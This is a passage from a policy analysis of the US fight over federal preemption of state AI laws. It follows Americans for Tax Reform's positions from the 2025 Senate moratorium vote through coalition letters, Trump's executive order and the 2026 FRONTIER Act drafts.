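Around noon the Senate passed the bill by 51 votes to 50, with Collins, Paul and Tillis voting against it. The House accepted the Senate's text on 3 July by 218 votes to 214, and Trump signed it the next day, according to Inside Privacy. Greene wrote after the Senate vote that "humans are safe for now".

### What the margin measures

Cruz had written the Senate version of the moratorium and defended it on the floor minutes before voting to remove it, so the vote does not show that all 99 senators who voted for removal opposed the moratorium. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes him acknowledging that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter".

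After Blackburn joined the Democrats, Republicans who voted to keep the moratorium would probably have lost anyway, and would have gone on record against 17 Republican governors. Party leaders also had more urgent problems. The Washington Times (2025) reported that at 6 a.m. they still lacked the 50 votes they needed for the bill itself.

The senators' declared positions give a better estimate of the real opposition than the final vote. The four Republican critics, Collins and all 47 Democrats would have made 52 votes, and a few of the senators who had voiced concerns might have joined them. On this count, the original ten-year pause would have narrowly lost, and one or two senators might have decided the outcome for the five-year version.

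If the Senate had removed the moratorium by a narrow vote, Thune might still have restored it. Opponents told Obsolete they feared he would do so in a "wraparound amendment", a late package of the majority's priorities that usually passes on party lines. Blackburn, Hawley and Johnson all voted for the package that the Senate adopted at the end of the session. If it had contained the moratorium, they would have had to choose between opposing the moratorium and supporting Trump's bill. After a 99–1 vote, Thune could hardly force that choice on them.

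The margin shows that support for the moratorium was either weak or politically awkward, at least at that moment. About an hour earlier, 21 Republicans, including Cruz, had voted for an amendment to end tax credits for wind and solar power, which failed 21–79. Senators were therefore willing to back a losing cause that night to put their support on record, but apart from Tillis, whose intention is uncertain, nobody did so for the moratorium. Cruz was pursuing preemption again later in the year.

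ATR appears to have published no reaction to the compromise or the vote. Its opponents had been more explicit about holding senators to account. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025) told senators that it would count their votes on the Cruz-Blackburn amendment in its ratings of members of Congress. The ACLU (2025) said the same about Cantwell and Markey's amendment, but neither amendment came to a vote.

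It is unclear whether ATR counted the vote on Blackburn's amendment in any of its ratings. Doing so would have been of little use, because it would have separated Tillis from every other senator and lowered the rating of Cruz, whose "hard work" on the moratorium Norquist had praised in June.

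## The coalition letters before and after the vote

Norquist has signed at least three joint letters on state AI laws. One went to Texas legislators before Congress took up the moratorium, and the other two went to Congress in January and March 2026. While the moratorium was before Congress, ATR seems to have backed it only in its own statements.

### The letter to Texas legislators

Norquist is the first of 24 signers of the Texas letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*. The signers opposed the draft Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, written by Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican in the Texas House. They did not date the letter, but they must have written it between late October 2024, when Capriglione released the draft, and 14 January 2025, when the legislative session they called "upcoming" opened.

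They argued that the draft copied California and Colorado, would hurt small companies more than large ones, and would make Texas unwelcoming to open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and modify. They wanted Texas to apply its current laws to AI and consider Utah's "light-touch" framework. They said Texas could then become "a model for others".

Ted Cruz was also interested in the bill. In May 2025, Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* described the bill as central to a debate Cruz had driven. Capriglione replaced the draft with a much narrower bill that dropped most of the duties on private companies, and Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June 2025. The signers therefore got much of what they wanted in Texas, though it is hard to tell how much their letter contributed.

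ATR had not changed its position when it asked Congress to suspend state AI laws for ten years, within months of recommending Utah's law as a model. Erwin (2024) had called for federal preemption before Capriglione released the draft. A group that wants very few AI rules can ask for a federal ban on state AI laws and, until it gets one, for the lightest state law available.

The reasons are harder to reconcile. The Texas letter assumes that a state can regulate AI well and that other states can learn from it, which is close to what the Republican governors later argued. In June 2025, Americans for Tax Reform's *ATR Backs Senate Commerce's A.I. Moratorium* objected to differing state laws "even if they are not totally egregious". On that view, even a good Utah law adds to the problem. The House version would probably also have stopped Utah from enforcing its requirement that companies tell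 people when they are interacting with AI, because that requirement applies only to AI.

### ATR's statements on the budget bill

The Senate Commerce Committee quoted Americans for Tax Reform (ATR) in its June 2025 collection of endorsements. The quotation came from a longer ATR statement, *Senate Commerce OBBB Draft Would Speed Innovation*, which discusses AI preemption but gives more space to spectrum auctions. In these auctions, the Federal Communications Commission sells companies exclusive licenses to use particular radio frequencies for purposes such as mobile phone networks.

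The Senate bill would let the commission hold auctions again and require it to find 800 megahertz of spectrum to sell, including 500 from frequencies reserved for the government. The House bill had set the total at 600 megahertz. ATR put the expected revenue at a little over $80 billion and thought this was too low, because congressional budget analysts halve their estimates in case an auction never takes place. The money would help Congress preserve the Trump tax cuts.

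The auctions therefore served ATR's main cause directly, and they easily satisfied the Byrd rule because they raised revenue. The moratorium raised none and came with $500 million in new spending. But ATR wrote that both should return in a later bill if the parliamentarian ruled them out.

ATR does not seem to have expected the moratorium. In May, Erwin called it "an unexpected treat" in *Energy and Commerce's Promising Reconciliation Bill* and doubted that it would pass the Senate. Erwin thought getting House Republicans on record in favor would be "valuable as a starting point" even if the moratorium failed. Congress later restored the spectrum auctions and dropped the moratorium.

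ATR appears to have signed no joint letter supporting the moratorium between May and July 2025. It is eighth of 41 entries on the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations*, which also includes Google, Meta and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, but those listed did not sign a common text. ATR did not sign the letter that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) organized on 9 June with five other national associations and many state and local chambers. It also did not sign the letter that seven small-business groups, including the U.S. Black Chambers (2025), sent on 27 June.

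The small-business groups gave a figure for compliance costs, which ATR's statements did not. They cited an estimate that California's draft rules on automated decisions would have cost each affected business between $21,874 and $32,810 in the first year. But California had since softened those rules, and the estimate covers only one state, so it does not show how much more a company would pay because states' rules differ.

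### From the Senate vote to the executive order

In *The Senate misses its moment on AI*, published on Digital Liberty's website after the 99–1 vote, Erwin called the moratorium the budget bill's "biggest missed opportunity" and urged Congress to try again in the next reconciliation bill. House Speaker Mike Johnson had announced one for the fall and possibly another for the spring, which Erwin counted as two more chances to pass preemption by simple majority.

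According to Erwin, the vote reflected "an agreement to drop the issue" for the sake of the wider bill and did not show how many senators opposed the moratorium. Cruz's vote to remove his own provision supports this, but the declared opponents probably had enough votes to defeat the ten-year version anyway. Erwin also used the earlier warning about California to answer Republicans who defended states' rights, writing that a vote against the moratorium empowered "Sacramento at the expense of Nashville".

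ATR also endorsed Cruz's next project, the SANDBOX Act, a bill to let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations. The Senate Commerce Committee includes ATR in its *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework*, which covers the bill. The endorsement fits ATR's general opposition to regulation better than its argument against a patchwork of state laws, since federal rules are already the same in every state.

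Supporters of preemption next tried to add it to the annual defense policy bill. On 2 December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Scalise said Republicans were still looking for another bill. Congress left preemption out of the defense bill despite pressure from Trump and the technology industry.

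Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. A president cannot displace state law simply by ordering it, so Trump used lawsuits and federal money. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* describes the main steps:

- the attorney general was to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce;
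- the commerce secretary was to identify state laws that conflicted with the order;
- the commerce secretary was also to set conditions within 90 days for states to receive their remaining BEAD money;
- the White House was to draft a proposal for Congress to preempt state laws.

The BEAD condition revived the Senate version's method of tying broadband money to state AI laws, this time without a vote in Congress. But it was narrower than the early Senate drafts. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access only to "non-deployment funds", the money left over after a state has paid for its new internet connections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

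### The two letters to Congress

On 28 January 2026, seven weeks after the order, ATR joined a coalition letter to Congress, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). The letter's 43 signers asked for a "targeted" measure to preempt some AI laws temporarily. They did not say for how long, or name any state law they wanted to suspend.

The 43 organizations wrote in January that their approach was "not about leaving AI unregulated". They said existing laws would still apply and Congress would use the time to develop a national framework. This goes further than Erwin's 2024 plan, which included no such framework. But all 43 organizations had to agree on the text, so it is weaker evidence of ATR's views than a statement by ATR alone.

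The signers also adopted Thierer and Frazier's point about large states setting national rules, saying this "undermines democratic accountability". Norquist had made a similar point in June when he warned about states that "run wild with overregulation", but he described them as a danger to American companies. The signers' argument was better suited to Republicans who had opposed the moratorium on grounds of self-government.

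The White House published its framework for legislation on 20 March. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) notes that the framework does not itself change the law. Its recommendations cover child safety, privacy and copyright as well as preemption. Congress was to enact them by the end of the year, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the framework would shield developers from lawsuits and would not create a new federal agency to write AI rules.

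Four days later, ATR signed a letter urging Congress to adopt the framework. Independent Women (2026), a conservative women's group, published the letter, which has 32 signatures. It never uses the word "preemption", though the framework calls for it. The signers accepted "an important role for the states" in enforcing laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud.

| | Moratorium ATR backed in June 2025 | Letter of 28 January 2026 | Letter of 24 March 2026 |
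|---|---|---|---|
| Length of preemption | Ten years | Temporary, no number given | No time limit mentioned |
| State laws affected | Most AI laws, with exceptions | "Certain" laws specific to AI | None named; states keep a role in child protection, fraud and consumer law |
| Federal rules | None required | A national framework, to follow | The White House framework |

The requests became less sweeping, at least in their wording. The January signers no longer wanted a ten-year halt, and the March signers no longer wanted Congress to block state laws without saying what would replace them. The change in scope is less clear. "Certain" laws could mean a few or nearly all of them, and a temporary measure can last ten years, as the Senate version's "temporary pause" would have.

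The March signers also did not say whether their concession on child protection, fraud and consumer law covers only general laws or would let states write new rules for AI, such as California's requirement that chatbots remind minors to take breaks. Sparing only general laws would add little to the House version, which Frazier and Thierer thought would have spared them anyway. Allowing new AI rules would matter much more. The signers left out discrimination in hiring and housing, the subject of some of the laws ATR objected to most, and the protection of artists' voices that Blackburn had demanded.

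Both letters mainly argue that a patchwork of state laws would cause the United States to fall behind. ATR's June statement gave the same warning. Neither letter estimates the size of the effect. The March signers said that nearly $3 trillion had been invested in AI and that Trump's approach was "working". These claims, like Norquist's wish to "keep American companies ahead", suggest that any serious harm from state laws still lay in the future.

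One of the January signers, CCIA, did have an estimate. In November 2025, its Trevor Wagener calculated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the result depends almost entirely on how much state laws are assumed to slow adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that CCIA supplied that assumption itself.

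### Who signed

No technology trade associations signed the Texas letter, but the trade associations CCIA, the Consumer Technology Association and NetChoice signed the January letter. The Consumer Technology Association and NetChoice signed again in March. The Consumer Technology Association had also given money to ATR.

CCIA did not sign the March letter, but this was hardly a break with the coalition. Its president, Matt Schruers, had welcomed the White House framework on the day of its release, while warning that an "overly restrictive approach" could lead to lawsuits. Of the 32 March signatures, 28 came from organizations that had also signed in January. The coalition had shrunk by about a quarter, though groups can miss a letter for many reasons, and the second letter had a more specific request.

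The letters have more signatures than separate organizations behind them. Norquist signed both letters for ATR, and Erwin signed both for Digital Liberty while working for ATR. The Senate Commerce Committee had also counted the two groups separately in its June 2025 collection of praise for the spectrum plan. It quoted Digital Liberty calling the plan "a great step forward for innovation", a phrase that also appears in ATR's statement.

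Several free-market groups signed both the Texas letter and the letters to Congress, but the National Taxpayers Union signed only the Texas letter. Its sister foundation wanted to leave the regulation of AI in hiring and housing to the states for now. Americans for Tax Reform and the National Taxpayers Union could both want Texas to regulate lightly without agreeing that Congress should make that decision for the state.

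### ATR and the bills of 2026

Supporters of a "national standard" disagreed about what it should be. Blackburn released her own 291-page draft in March. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *TPA Urges National AI Standard Without Red Tape* said the draft "utterly fails" to provide light-touch rules and compared it to European regulation. The alliance had signed all three letters with ATR.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, followed with a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. It would have preempted, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people and companies use AI. The draft would have overridden California's requirement that developers publish summaries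 of their training data, and replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, which the draft defined as risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that developers would have had to report serious safety incidents. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, by Samp, Tobey and colleagues, also lists mandatory audits by outside firms.

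The sponsors of the Great American AI Act asked for public comments before formally introducing it, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). ATR appears to have taken no public position on the draft. The draft offered the temporary preemption that ATR had requested in January, but it would have left state laws on deployment in place, and one of ATR's main complaints, in June 2025, was about the patchwork of laws facing deployers. It also included audits and fines, and Norquist had opposed Texas's draft because of its compliance costs and penalties. But the federal requirements would have applied only to very large developers, so the objection about small companies would be weaker.

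Others opposed the draft because it preempted too much. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states also wrote to Congress opposing it (MacKenzie, *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*). The free-market legal group WLF (2026) concluded that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even with Trump's support.

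On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a smaller bill drawn from the draft, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It covers only developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, a threshold meant to capture the most advanced systems. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas the bill covered: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting.

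By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan released a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that would change its preemption clause to set a federal minimum, so states could keep or pass laws that protected people more strongly. She had not published the full text by the end of the month.

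A floor would give developers a common minimum standard, but they would still have to follow any stricter state law. As of December 2026, Congress has not enacted preemption in any form, and the White House's year-end deadline is approaching. After the 2025 vote, Erwin warned that Democrats could win the midterms. They won the House, so from January supporters of preemption will need Democratic votes there.
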